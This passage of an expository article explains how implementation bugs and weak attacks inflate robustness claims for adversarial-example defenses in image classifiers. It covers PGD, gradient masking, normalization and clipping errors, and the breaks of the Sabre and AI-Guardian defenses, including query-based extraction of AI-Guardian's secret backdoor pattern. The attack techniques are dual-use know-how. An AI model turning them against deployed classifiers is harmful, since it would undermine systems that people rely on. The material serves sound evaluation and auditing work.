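# Implementation Bugs and Evaluation Errors in Adversarial Defenses: How Reading the Code Breaks Them

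## What a robustness claim rests on, and where code can make it wrong

An image classifier assigns a picture one of a fixed list of labels. Neural networks do this well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can often make a network mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and a defense is any change to the network, its training or its input that aims to prevent the error. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defenses. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) reports that only a handful have held up.

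Some defenses failed only when researchers used a new kind of attack. Others failed against an ordinary attack once somebody corrected a mistake in the evaluation code. A recent example is Sabre, a defense accepted at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) corrected one line of Sabre's code, and the defense's accuracy under attack fell to 0% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

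### Definitions

For an input x, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines x′ as an adversarial example if the model misclassifies it and its distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. A common distance measure for images is the max-norm, the largest change to any colour value. Under this measure, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A white-box claim assumes the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defense.

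Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attack. What people actually want to know is a little different: for what share of the test inputs does no permitted change at all cause an error? Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed this worst case through the loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse:

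$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and S for the set of permitted changes. Theoretical work such as *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) still starts from the same worst case. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, which is too many to try every permitted combination. Evaluators therefore search using the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to each value raises the loss.

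The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step of the full permitted size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Such a small change works because its effects add up across pixels. If a linear unit has n weights of average magnitude m, the step shifts its output by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits.

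Projected gradient descent, PGD, repeats the move in smaller steps of size α and returns to the permitted region after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)\Big)$$

The operator Π is the projection, which under the max-norm is just clipping (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*). With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, a pixel that starts at 0.50 reaches 0.53 after three steps in one direction. A fourth step takes it to 0.54, and the projection returns it to 0.53. A further clip keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the result is still an image.

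All of this needs a gradient that points toward adversarial examples. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classification. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Yet an attacker who added 0.02 to a pixel at 0.54 would change its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) also describes masking caused by random operations, which make any single gradient misleading, and by very deep computations, in which gradients vanish or explode.

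Their remedy for the rounding case is backward pass differentiable approximation, BPDA. The program runs the awkward operation g unchanged in the forward pass. In the backward pass, where it computes the gradient, it substitutes the slope of a smooth stand-in. If g(x) ≈ x, the stand-in can be the identity function, and then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

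*advertorch v0.1* (2019) describes an attack library in which the user can substitute a gradient by wrapping the defense with one line of code. Because the substitute gradient is only approximate, wrapping an operation that doesn't need it weakens the attack. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that, in a check on two images, plain PGD always did better than PGD with a substitute gradient (BPDA), which suggests that the models' own gradients were usable.

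An adaptive attack is tailored to the details of a particular defense. A simple example is using BPDA against a defense's rounding step. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks with few settings to tune, is a widely used standard test, but Carlini points out that it is not adaptive.

### Why measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

Fix a set of test inputs and an attack A. Let R be the share of inputs for which every point within the budget gets the right label, and let R_A be the share that get the right label at the one point A returns. An input that withstands every permitted change also withstands the change that A picked. Hence

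$$R \le R_A$$

and the gap consists of inputs whose adversarial examples A failed to find. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, made this argument in terms of loss and called the gap the model's obscurity to the attack. Ordinary test loss has no such bias, they observe: it is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, and more test images bring it closer to the truth. More test images do nothing for a weak attack.

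A high R_A can therefore come from a robust model or from an attack that does not work, and the number alone does not show which. Zimmermann's group checks whether an attack works by planting adversarial examples in a modified model and seeing whether the attack finds them. Re-evaluations of two CIFAR-10 defenses, at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, illustrate both cases. PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, kept 75% accuracy under the original attack but less than 10% under a stronger attack by Uesato and colleagues. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, originally kept 47%, and Athalye and colleagues also measured 47% when they attacked it, so the original figures ranked the less robust defense higher.

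The inequality holds only if the attack stays within the budget and the score comes from the defended model itself. Code that lets the perturbation exceed ε can push R_A below R, making the defense look worse than it is. Authors probably notice such an error fairly soon because it spoils their result, whereas an error that cripples the attack makes the defense look successful. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them.

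### New attacks and corrected evaluations

In 2018, breaking a defense could require inventing a new attack method. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They developed BPDA and adapted two other techniques to get past the masking, and broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. Calling the original evaluations buggy for leaving out a method that had not yet been published would be harsh.

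By 2020 that excuse mostly no longer held. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen more defenses with tools already in the literature and concluded that the problem was "methodological rather than technical". Their attacks still took thought, because they had to tailor each one to its defense.

Zimmermann and colleagues found that the evaluation code for a defense by Sarkar and colleagues failed to freeze the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale internal values, so the model behaved differently during the attack. When they froze the layers and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%. Neither change was a new idea. Because they report only the combined effect, it is unclear how much of the drop the bug caused.

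Using BPDA can be both an adaptive attack and a repair. The first correction to Sabre removed a BPDA wrapper that the defense did not need. The authors then released a revised version with a rounding step, and Carlini broke it by inserting a wrapper. This was an adaptive attack by any definition, since the wrapper targeted a particular rounding step. It was also a repair, because the authors had written the rounding function to supply a useful gradient, but its gradient pointed the wrong way.

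A workable way to classify a break is to check whether the code does what the paper describes. If it doesn't, the critic breaks the defense by correcting the evaluation. If the code matches the paper but the attack is too weak for the defense, the critic has to design a stronger one. The defense by Yang and colleagues, which tries to detect and reject adversarial inputs, is an example of the second case, because the original attack targeted only the classifier, not the detector. Zimmermann and colleagues built an attack to fool both, which reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

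### The evaluation code, stage by stage

A PGD evaluation fits in about a dozen lines. In this pseudocode, `defended` is the whole system: any preprocessor, any normalization, and the classifier.

```
defended.eval()
correct = 0
for x, y in test_set:                  # pixel values in [0, 1]
    adv = clip(x + uniform_noise(-eps, eps), 0, 1)
    repeat steps times:
        loss = cross_entropy(defended(adv), y)
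        g = gradient of loss with respect to adv
        adv = adv + alpha * sign(g)
        adv = clip(adv, x - eps, x + eps)
        adv = clip(adv, 0, 1)
    if defended(adv) predicts y: correct = correct + 1
robust_accuracy = correct / size(test_set)
```

**Data loading.** A wrong flag in the loading call can select the training images instead of the test images. Clean and robust accuracy are then measured on images the model was trained on, and both tend to come out too high.

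The size of a perturbation budget ε depends on the scale of the pixel values. Uesato and colleagues write ε = 8 for pixels from 0 to 255, Athalye and colleagues write 0.031 for nearly the same budget on pixels from 0 to 1, and Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.1 on a preprocessed CIFAR-10 whose standard deviation was roughly 0.5. If the loader divides every pixel by a standard deviation of 0.25 and the attack applies a budget of 8/255 to the result, the attack can change the original pixels by only 2/255, a quarter of the budget stated in the paper.

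A preprocessor defense transforms the input before passing it to an ordinary classifier. If the attack loop calls only the classifier while the scoring line calls the full system, the attack computes its perturbation without the transformation, and the perturbation survives that step only by luck. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an evaluation that removed a JPEG compression step from the model under attack.

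Calling `eval()` puts the model in evaluation mode, where batch normalization uses stored averages. Without that call, the layers recompute their statistics from the images in the current batch, so the network under attack changes from step to step. The error in Sarkar's evaluation was in how the model's mode was set.

**Loss and gradient.** The attack maximizes the loss, but robustness is measured by counting errors, and the point with the highest loss can be one the model classifies correctly. Suppose class 1 is correct and the attacker can reach two points. The model gives the three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at the first point, and 0.45, 0.55 and 0 at the second. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, is about 0.92 at the first point and 0.80 at the second, so maximizing it leads to the first point and misses the error at the second.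 *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) constructs such a case with a single-layer, three-class network. A margin loss, the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, avoids the problem because it is negative exactly when the model errs.

An attack that takes seven steps of 1/255 from the original image cannot reach the edge of an 8/255 budget. Projection errors can also favour the attacker. If the code clips around the previous `adv` instead of around `x`, the perturbation can grow with each step until it exceeds the budget. The last clip, to the valid pixel range, is easy to leave out. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes it as something the user may configure.

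PGD may find an adversarial example at step 12 but move by step 40 to a point the model classifies correctly. Code that checks only the final point then wrongly records a success for the defense. Pintor and colleagues found this problem in the PGD implementations of four widely used attack libraries.

### What a found bug proves

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. Someone can reject a proof that P ≠ NP by replying that "there is a flaw in your proof on line 9", without having to show that P = NP. The theorem may still be true, but the flawed proof is not a reason to believe it. In adversarial robustness, critics have instead had to produce adversarial examples before a defense was considered broken. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that this puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, and that the starting assumption should be that a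 defense is not robust.

They are right about the burden, but a bug in the evaluation code removes the evidence for the robustness figure without showing that the figure is false. Once somebody fixes the code and reruns it, robust accuracy may collapse, fall a little, or stay the same.

To refute a robustness claim, a critic needs inputs that lie within the stated budget, hold valid pixel values, and get a wrong label from the unmodified defense. The critic can search for them by any method, including switching off part of the defense or using a different model, as long as the final check runs on the complete system. Carlini and colleagues insist that the budget be the one stated in the claim. If a paper claims robustness up to a Euclidean distance of 1.5, examples within a max-norm distance of 0.1 may be worth publishing, but they refute the claim only if they also fall within the Euclidean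 limit.

Even a clear refutation applies only to the defense as it was implemented and tested. Tramèr and colleagues, who broke thirteen defenses, explicitly do not conclude that the underlying techniques have no merit. They say some version of these techniques might help, if a strong evaluation supported it.

A correct proof settles its theorem, but a correct evaluation still gives only an upper bound on true robustness, R ≤ R_A, with a smaller R_A at best. Pintor and colleagues note that a stronger attack may still break a defense whose evaluation passes all of their automatic checks. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within ε of a given input. Certificates cover only the inputs for which someone has computed them.

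## Screening the published numbers and reproducing them

An auditor can find some evaluation errors from the published paper alone. Some reported accuracies are impossible for any classifier at the stated perturbation budget, and some pairs of results cannot both come from a working attack. Carlini and colleagues included such tests in a 2019 checklist, along with advice on attack settings and code release. They included an item only if they knew of several broken evaluations whose flaw it would have exposed. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has since accepted two defenses, AI-Guardian in 2023 and Sabre in 2024, whose published figures fail several of the tests.

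### Budgets large enough to erase the image

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker has a max-norm budget of 0.5. A black pixel can rise to 0.5, a white pixel can fall to 0.5, and every other value is closer still. The attacker can therefore turn every test image into the same solid grey. A classifier gives this grey image one label no matter which picture it started as, and that label is right only for pictures of one class. If n_k of the N test images belong to class k, then robust accuracy R satisfies

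$$R \le \max_k \frac{n_k}{N}$$

With ten equally common classes, the ceiling is 10%. It is 11.35% on the slightly uneven MNIST test set, where the most common digit, 1, accounts for 1,135 of the 10,000 images. Answering at random doesn't raise the ceiling, because the expected score on the grey image is then a weighted average of the class shares, which can't exceed the largest share. The ceiling doesn't apply if a defense can reject the grey image instead of classifying it and the rejection counts as a success.

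A budget of 0.5 matters only because it is half the pixel range. For audio samples between −1 and 1, the equivalent budget is 1, and the input with every sample at the midpoint is silence.

Weaker limits hold at smaller budgets. If two test images with different labels are a max-norm distance d apart, the image halfway between them is within d/2 of both, and the label the model gives it must be wrong for at least one of them. Carlini and colleagues give a related limit for Euclidean distance on MNIST. The median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so they consider any claim above that infeasible, since an attacker could swap in the other digit.

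### Sabre at a budget of 0.5

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) presents a preprocessor defense that filters an input's frequencies and reconstructs the input before classification. Its reported accuracy at ε = 0.5 is far above the ceiling, although two sources give different values. Carlini's paper on Sabre gives 92.66% and doesn't name the dataset. GPT-4 estimated that figure from a screenshot of a plot, so the two decimal places mean little. The blog post *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) gives "over 60%" on MNIST. The two values may describe different plots, or one may be a poor reading. The lower value is safer to cite because its dataset is named, and it is still about 50 points above the ceiling.

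Diallo and Patras replied that an attack need not find the grey image. They are right, since PGD follows the gradient and nothing steers it toward grey, so an evaluation can report 60% at this budget. But that number doesn't measure robustness. Measured accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and here the attack must have missed adversarial examples for about half of the test images. Setting every pixel to 0.5 would have found them with one line of code and no access to the model.

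The bound does not refute Sabre's claims at smaller budgets. At 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST, a person can often still read the digit, and high robust accuracy is possible in principle. But there is little reason to trust the results at 0.3 of an attack that fails so badly at 0.5.

### Comparing the results in a paper with each other

Giving an attacker an extra option can't weaken the best available attack, because the attacker can ignore the option. Several checks follow from this.

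**Clean accuracy.** Leaving the input alone is always a permitted attack. An optimal attacker therefore never leaves robust accuracy above clean accuracy. On Speech Commands, a set of short recordings of spoken words, Sabre's reported clean accuracy was 83.57%. Under three attacks its reported accuracy was 91.21%, 95.40% and 95.68%, the last against PGD with 20 steps. (Carlini's blog post gives 94% for accuracy under attack, which is close to the average of the three.)

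The 12.11-point difference between 83.57% and 95.68% is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with separate random samples of 1,000 recordings for the two figures, the standard error of the difference would be only about 1.3 points. If both figures come from the same recordings, the attack changed at least 12.11% of them from a wrong label to the right one.

Sabre's authors argued that it removes noise, which also helps on inputs nobody has attacked. If so, the clean score should already include the benefit, because unmodified recordings pass through the same filter. Carlini gave a simpler answer that doesn't depend on how the filter works. If the explanation were right, attack(x) = x, which returns its input unchanged, would be a stronger attack than the ones in the paper, because it would lower accuracy to 83.57%, while PGD left it at 95.68%.

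An auditor should rule out two ordinary explanations before looking for a bug in the gradients. The paper may report clean accuracy measured without the defense, in which case the two figures describe different systems. Or it may report robust accuracy only on the inputs that the model already classified correctly. In that case, 95.68% would be the share of those inputs that survived the attack, and robust accuracy over the whole test set would be 0.8357 × 0.9568, or about 80%. That result would be possible, but its label would be misleading. If neither explanation applies, the attack is probably moving inputs in a direction that helps the classifier.

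**Perturbation budget.** Everything within 0.1 of an image is also within 0.2 of it, so a larger budget cannot help the defender. Accuracy should therefore fall or stay level as the budget grows. Small rises can come from random starting points, and sometimes from a step size that suits one budget better than another. An evaluator can remove these rises by reusing every adversarial example found at a smaller budget when testing larger ones. A large rise means the attack is failing on many images that it already fooled the model with at a smaller budget.

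Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the plot until attacks succeed on every input. Whether a budget is large depends on the data. They say that max-norm noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, so a defense that still does well at that budget deserves suspicion, even though the budget is far below the level where the grey-image bound applies.

**Number of steps.** PGD should do more damage than FGSM because it takes many steps instead of one. Carlini points out that in Sabre's published results, PGD with 100 steps did less damage than FGSM. This check is a little looser than the others because PGD with small steps doesn't literally contain FGSM's single large step, so FGSM may do better on a few images. If FGSM does better across a whole test set, the gradients PGD follows are probably not helping the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at each step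 for a single input to see whether the attack makes steady progress, and trying a smaller step size if it doesn't.

If a paper reports accuracy at several step counts and doubling the steps still lowers it noticeably, the attack had not converged, and the reported accuracy is too high. For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps.

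White-box attacks should succeed more often than attacks that only query the model or that transfer adversarial examples built on a different model, because an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them. When the query or transfer attacks succeed more often, the usual reason is gradient masking. Average success rates can hide this. If the gradient attack breaks 60 images out of 100 and the query attack breaks 50, the order looks right, but 20 of those 50 may be images on which the gradient attack failed. Carlini and colleagues therefore want the attacks compared image by image.

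**Baselines.** Most papers compare their defense with older ones whose robustness others have already measured. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 47% at a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. If a new paper reports 70% for the same model at the same budget, its attack is probably too weak, and it has probably overstated the new defense's robustness too. If it reports 20%, the baseline may be badly trained or the budget may be larger than the paper states, and either would make the new defense look better by comparison. Carlini also found a wrong baseline figure for adversarial training in Sabre's paper.

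The right value for a baseline is the one measured under the strongest known attack. If a paper claimed 99% for its defense and a later attack reduced it to 80%, Carlini and colleagues say new papers should cite 80%, because the original result is wrong.

### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian relies on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the input switches on. Zhu, Zhang and Chen (2023) trained a network to classify images normally but shuffle its class labels whenever a secret pattern covers part of the image. The deployed system adds the pattern to every input and then undoes the shuffle. The backdoor's effect is meant to override the attacker's perturbation. *AI-Guardian* reports that, on average, this cut attack success from 97.3% to 3.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9%.

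Attack success can be low at a small budget, but the low rates reported at large budgets are impossible. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (Carlini, 2023) notes a reported attack success rate of at most 30% at a max-norm budget of 2.0, and Carlini's later blog post gives roughly the same rate for a budget of 2.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 1.0 already lets the attacker replace any image with any other. As long as the model gives different labels to at least two images, the attacker can always choose one with a different label, so success should be 100% at any budget of 1.0 or more.

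The plots also show attack success falling in places as the budget grows. This shouldn't happen, because an attacker with a larger budget can reuse every success from a smaller one. On MNIST, AutoPGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0.

In another experiment, the attacker could overwrite the central 90% of an image, yet the reported attack success rate was below 15%. Carlini's 2023 paper calls this result exceptionally unlikely but not mathematically impossible, since a model could in principle use only the border. His blog post calls it impossible and adds that almost all MNIST digits lie entirely within the central 90%. For MNIST, the blog post is close to right. If two digits have the same blank border, the attacker can turn one into the other, and a model that classifies both correctly before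 the attack must then give the wrong answer. For images with useful detail near the edge, the 2023 paper's milder wording is better.

AI-Guardian also fails a check that involves no accuracy figures. A defense may keep a secret, as encryption does with a key, but Carlini and colleagues ask anyone proposing such a defense to justify that an attacker cannot extract the secret by querying the system. Zhu and colleagues reported that existing backdoor detection and model inversion methods could not recover AI-Guardian's secret pattern, but according to Carlini, they did not try to extract it by querying the defended model.

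Doing so was easy. The pattern hides the pixels it covers, so changing one of those pixels has no effect on the output. Carlini queried the system with an all-black image and then with images with a single pixel lit. For a 28 × 28 MNIST image, this takes 785 queries and reveals which pixels the pattern covers. He recovered the shuffle by testing which wrong label was easiest to induce for each class in the undefended network. To find the pattern itself, he searched for one that reproduced the outputs he had already collected.

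Carlini used all three secrets to attack Zhu and colleagues' own models at a budget of 0.25, the same as in the original evaluation. His attack produced the wrong label he had chosen in 92% of cases and reduced accuracy to 0%. In the introduction to his paper, he says robustness fell from a claimed 98% to 8%. That 8% appears to be the share of inputs that did not get the chosen label, all of which were still misclassified. Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the attack works.

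### What it means to pass

Some authors run these checks on their own defenses. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that PGD beat FGSM and that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, and it also tests whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing at large budgets. *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) reports that unbounded attacks succeeded on every input. It also reports that its method did worse than adversarial training on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with 32.91% accuracy under a 20-step attack compared with 43.43%.

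Passing these checks makes an evaluation more credible, but a weak attack can pass too. For example, an attack might find an adversarial example only when the budget is at least twice the smallest one that would suffice. If a budget of 0.2 is enough to fool the model on every image, measured accuracy would still fall to zero by 0.4 without ever rising on the way. The plot would look fine, but it may show high accuracy at 0.2, where the model has no robustness. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect that some useless defenses would satisfy all of them, and they name adversarial training as a strong defense that does not. Unlike context-dependent recommendations, which may have good exceptions, the exact bounds have none. No classifier that must label every input can have 60% robust accuracy on MNIST at a budget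 of 0.5.

### Reproducing the result before changing the code

Once the auditor has the code, it is safer to reproduce the clean accuracy first, then the published attack result, and only then edit the code. If the auditor starts by fixing a suspicious line and accuracy drops when the attack is rerun, it is hard to know why. The fix may be responsible, but the downloaded weights may also be the wrong ones, or the auditor may have broken the classifier while installing it.

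The auditor needs the model that produced the paper's reported numbers. Carlini and colleagues ask authors to release that exact model and a one-line script that runs the complete defense on an input. They treat the source code as the definitive description of a defense, since a conference paper may be too short for every detail. Without the code, the auditor has to re-implement the defense, which is slow. Athalye's group spent five times longer re-implementing the ICLR defenses than attacking them. The auditor should also record which version of the code they test, because authors may change it after a critic contacts them, as Sabre's authors did more than once.

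A reviewer should run the complete defense on the unmodified test set before attacking it. A deterministic model tested on the same 10,000 images should match the published accuracy almost exactly. Different library versions may change the predictions for a few borderline images, but a one-point gap amounts to 100 images and needs an explanation. If the published accuracy is 90% on 1,000 randomly chosen images, the standard error is about 0.95 points, so a gap of one or two points means little. A randomized defense needs several runs.

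The size of the gap is a clue to its cause:

- Accuracy near 10% on ten classes suggests that the weights did not load, that the labels are in a different order, or that the network expects pixels on a different scale.
- Accuracy a few points too low is more typical of a wrong resize or normalization step, or of a model still in training mode.
- Accuracy that is too high may mean that the loader is reading training images.
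- If the figure matches only with the defense switched off, the authors probably reported the clean accuracy of the undefended classifier.

When Carlini ran the released Sabre code without modifying it, clean accuracy on MNIST was 10%. An attack result on such a model is worthless, because a network that gives every digit the same label also scores about 10%, and no attack can change its answers.

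The next run should use the paper's original attack with the same budget, step count, step size and choice of images. A match indicates that this code and this model produced the published number. It doesn't show that the evaluation is correct, because the run would also reproduce any bug in it.

If the released code gives lower robust accuracy than the paper reports, the authors may have corrected something while preparing the release, or the paper's figures may come from a different model. The auditor should ask them, because the discrepancy alone could be the whole finding. If robust accuracy is higher, the attack may have stopped working in the released version. For example, Sabre's unmodified code gave 100%, compared with the stated 93%. A perfect score is suspicious in any case, and a quick first test is whether the attack changed the inputs at all.

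When the mismatch persists, the auditor can still attack the released system, but the result applies to that release. Whether it also applies to the system in the paper depends on how the authors explain the difference. Carlini accepts that code can pick up bugs when researchers clean it up for publication, but he objected that Sabre's corrected release contained a component the paper had never described.

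An auditor who edits a defense's code should make one change at a time and rerun the full evaluation after each. The first correction to Sabre changed a single line, so that line accounts for the fall in accuracy. The repair of Sarkar's defense combined two changes, so their separate effects are unknown. Every rerun should also measure clean accuracy. If an edit brings robust accuracy to 0% and clean accuracy down to 10%, the auditor has broken the classifier and learned nothing about the attack.

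Carlini began attacking AI-Guardian without its code, using a re-implementation that GPT-4 wrote from the paper's description. He trained 100 models with different secrets, and on each one his attack produced the label he chose more than 90% of the time. These models were his interpretation of the defense, because the paper did not define how to generate a new secret beyond advice to try different patterns. When he received the official models, he converted their weights to his own framework, and the attack succeeded 92% of the time. The similar results suggest that the re-implementation was faithful, but only the test on the official models refutes the published claim.

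## Checking that the attack and the score use the same input and model

After reproducing the published result, the auditor can look for the error. A good place to start is the path an image takes from its file to the network. Evaluation code usually rescales the pixels, and a budget of 8/255 allows a different amount of change at each scale.

### Following one pixel

A pixel in a CIFAR-10 image might have a red value of 200 in the file. The loader divides it by 255, which gives 0.784. Most code then normalizes it by subtracting the average red value of the training images, 0.491, and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.247, so the network receives 1.186. On this scale, black is −1.99 and full red is 2.06.

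A budget of 8/255 should let the attacker raise this pixel to 208, which the network receives as 1.313. Suppose instead that the attack works on the normalized values and adds 8/255, or 0.031, to 1.186. The result is 1.217, and converting it back gives a red value of 202. Dividing by 0.247 stretched the scale about fourfold, so the same number now buys a quarter of the change:

$$0.247 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx \frac{2}{255}$$

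This error alone can push a result above the grey-image ceiling. At a stated budget of 0.5, the attack can change a pixel's red value by only 0.12, which is far too little to turn every image grey.

Clipping goes wrong in a similar way. Attack code often clips its output to the range 0 to 1, which is correct for pixels but not for normalized values. Normalized values of 0 and 1 correspond to red values of about 0.491 and 0.738, so the clip forces every pixel's red value into that range. If the clip comes after the projection, a red value of 0.2 jumps to 0.491. This change of 74/255 far exceeds the budget of 8/255, which favours the attacker. If the projection comes last, it pulls the value back to 8/255 above the original. The value then rises by the full budget on every run, whatever the gradient. This favours the defender, because the attack can no longer control that value.

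The simplest repair is to make normalization the first layer of the defended model:

```
def defended(x):                     # x holds pixels from 0 to 1
    return network((x - mean) / std)
```

The attack now handles only ordinary pixels, so the budget and the clip keep their usual meaning. PGD needs no other change under the max-norm because its steps use only the sign of the gradient. The new layer divides the gradient by a positive number, which doesn't change its sign.

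Copying settings from another project is risky because normalization formulas differ even for the same network. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) lists three for ImageNet models. The attack tool ZOO converts a pixel value i in the file to i/255 − 0.5 for the Inception-v3 network. The Keras library uses 2i/255 − 1 for the same network, and i minus an average for its VGG and ResNet models. A change of 8 in the file therefore becomes 0.031, 0.063 or 8, depending on the formula. Reusing ε = 0.031 from ZOO with Keras's Inception-v3 halves the allowed change, and reusing it with the VGG formula allows a change of about a thirtieth of one pixel step.

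### Pixels that no image can have

Other mistakes make a defense look worse than it is. If the code never clips pixels to the valid range, a pixel at 0.99 can rise to 1.02, which no image file can store. This matters most on MNIST, where the background is exactly 0. With a budget of 0.3, the attack can push the whole background to −0.3, which never occurs in training. Using a budget of 8 on a scale from 0 to 1 is a worse mistake, since it lets the attacker replace the entire image.

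Attack code normally enforces the budget with its own projection step, so a bug in that step goes unnoticed unless a separate check measures the result. The final norm check should therefore use the original image, reloaded from its file, and the budget stated in the paper.

Rounding can cause a subtler mismatch between the attacked input and the scored one. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, but attacks produce values in between. Saving an adversarial image rounds these values, and the model may then label the image correctly again. Bu and colleagues tested 20 public tools, mostly attacks, for this problem at their default settings. Fourteen lost some of their successes, and eight of those lost more than half.

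Rounding hurt attacks that look for the smallest successful change the most. An attack that Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* fell from 100% success to 10% on ImageNet. DeepFool, which also seeks a minimal change, fell from 100% to 23%. Such attacks stop just past the point where the label changes, so rounding, which moves each pixel by up to half a step, can undo them. FGSM moves pixels by the full budget, and its success on MNIST fell only from 98.61% to 98.58%. That small drop occurred because its budget of 0.3 equals 76.5 pixel steps, which is not a whole number. When Bu and colleagues set the budget to 76/255, rounding did not reduce the attack's success.

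Bu and colleagues probably converted the released tool's output without searching neighbouring whole-number images, a step Carlini and Wagner described for restoring the attack where necessary. That would explain the drop to 10%, even though Carlini and Wagner wrote that rounding degrades an adversarial example only slightly and counted a success only after rounding. If so, 10% is what a user gets by saving the images without repairing them, and is a poor measure of the attack at its best. Bu and colleagues also warn against ranking the tools by these figures, since datasets and settings differed.

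Whether unrounded examples count depends on the claim. A defense for uploaded photographs only has to withstand images that a file can store, whereas much academic work lets the attacker give the network any values between 0 and 1. An auditor who wants to refute a claim should round the examples, because an attack that still succeeds after rounding counts in both cases.

Rounding can also push a pixel past the perturbation limit. A limit of 0.031 is 7.905 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, so a change of that size rounds to 8 steps, which is slightly over the limit. Rounding toward the original value avoids this.

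In the table below, `x` is the original image and `adv` the attacked one, both as pixels from 0 to 1.

| Error | Favours | Symptom | One-line test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget applied to normalized values | Defender | Accuracy falls too slowly as the budget grows | `(adv - x).abs().max() * 255` should be about 8; this error gives about 2 |
| Normalized values clipped to 0–1 | Attacker if the clip comes last, defender if the projection does | Washed-out images, or dark pixels that always rise by the full budget | `clip(z) == z` should hold for every clean normalized input `z` |
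| No clip to the valid range | Attacker | Accuracy recovers when the images are saved | `adv.min() >= 0 and adv.max() <= 1` |
| Budget of 8 on a 0–1 scale | Attacker | Unrecognizable images and accuracy near zero | `(adv - x).abs().max() * 255` far exceeds 8 |
| Budget of 8/255 on a 0–255 scale | Defender | Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy | `(adv - x).abs().max() * 255` gives 0.03 |
| Projection missing, or around the wrong image | Attacker | The perturbation grows with the number of steps | `(adv - x).abs().max() <= eps + 1e-6` |
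| Scoring unrounded values when the claim concerns files | Attacker | Accuracy rises after saving and reloading | Score `round(adv * 255) / 255` as well |

The code that saves images needs its own test. A clean image should come back identical after it is saved and loaded. Some conversions drop the fraction instead of rounding, which turns 207.99 into 207, and JPEG compression alters pixels throughout the image. Bu and colleagues found many GitHub issues in which users asked why their adversarial examples stopped working after saving. The users had no easy way to tell a rounding effect from a bug.

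### Transforms that differ between training, attack and scoring

Researchers often write training, attack and scoring as separate scripts, each with its own list of transforms. The scripts can become inconsistent without causing an error.

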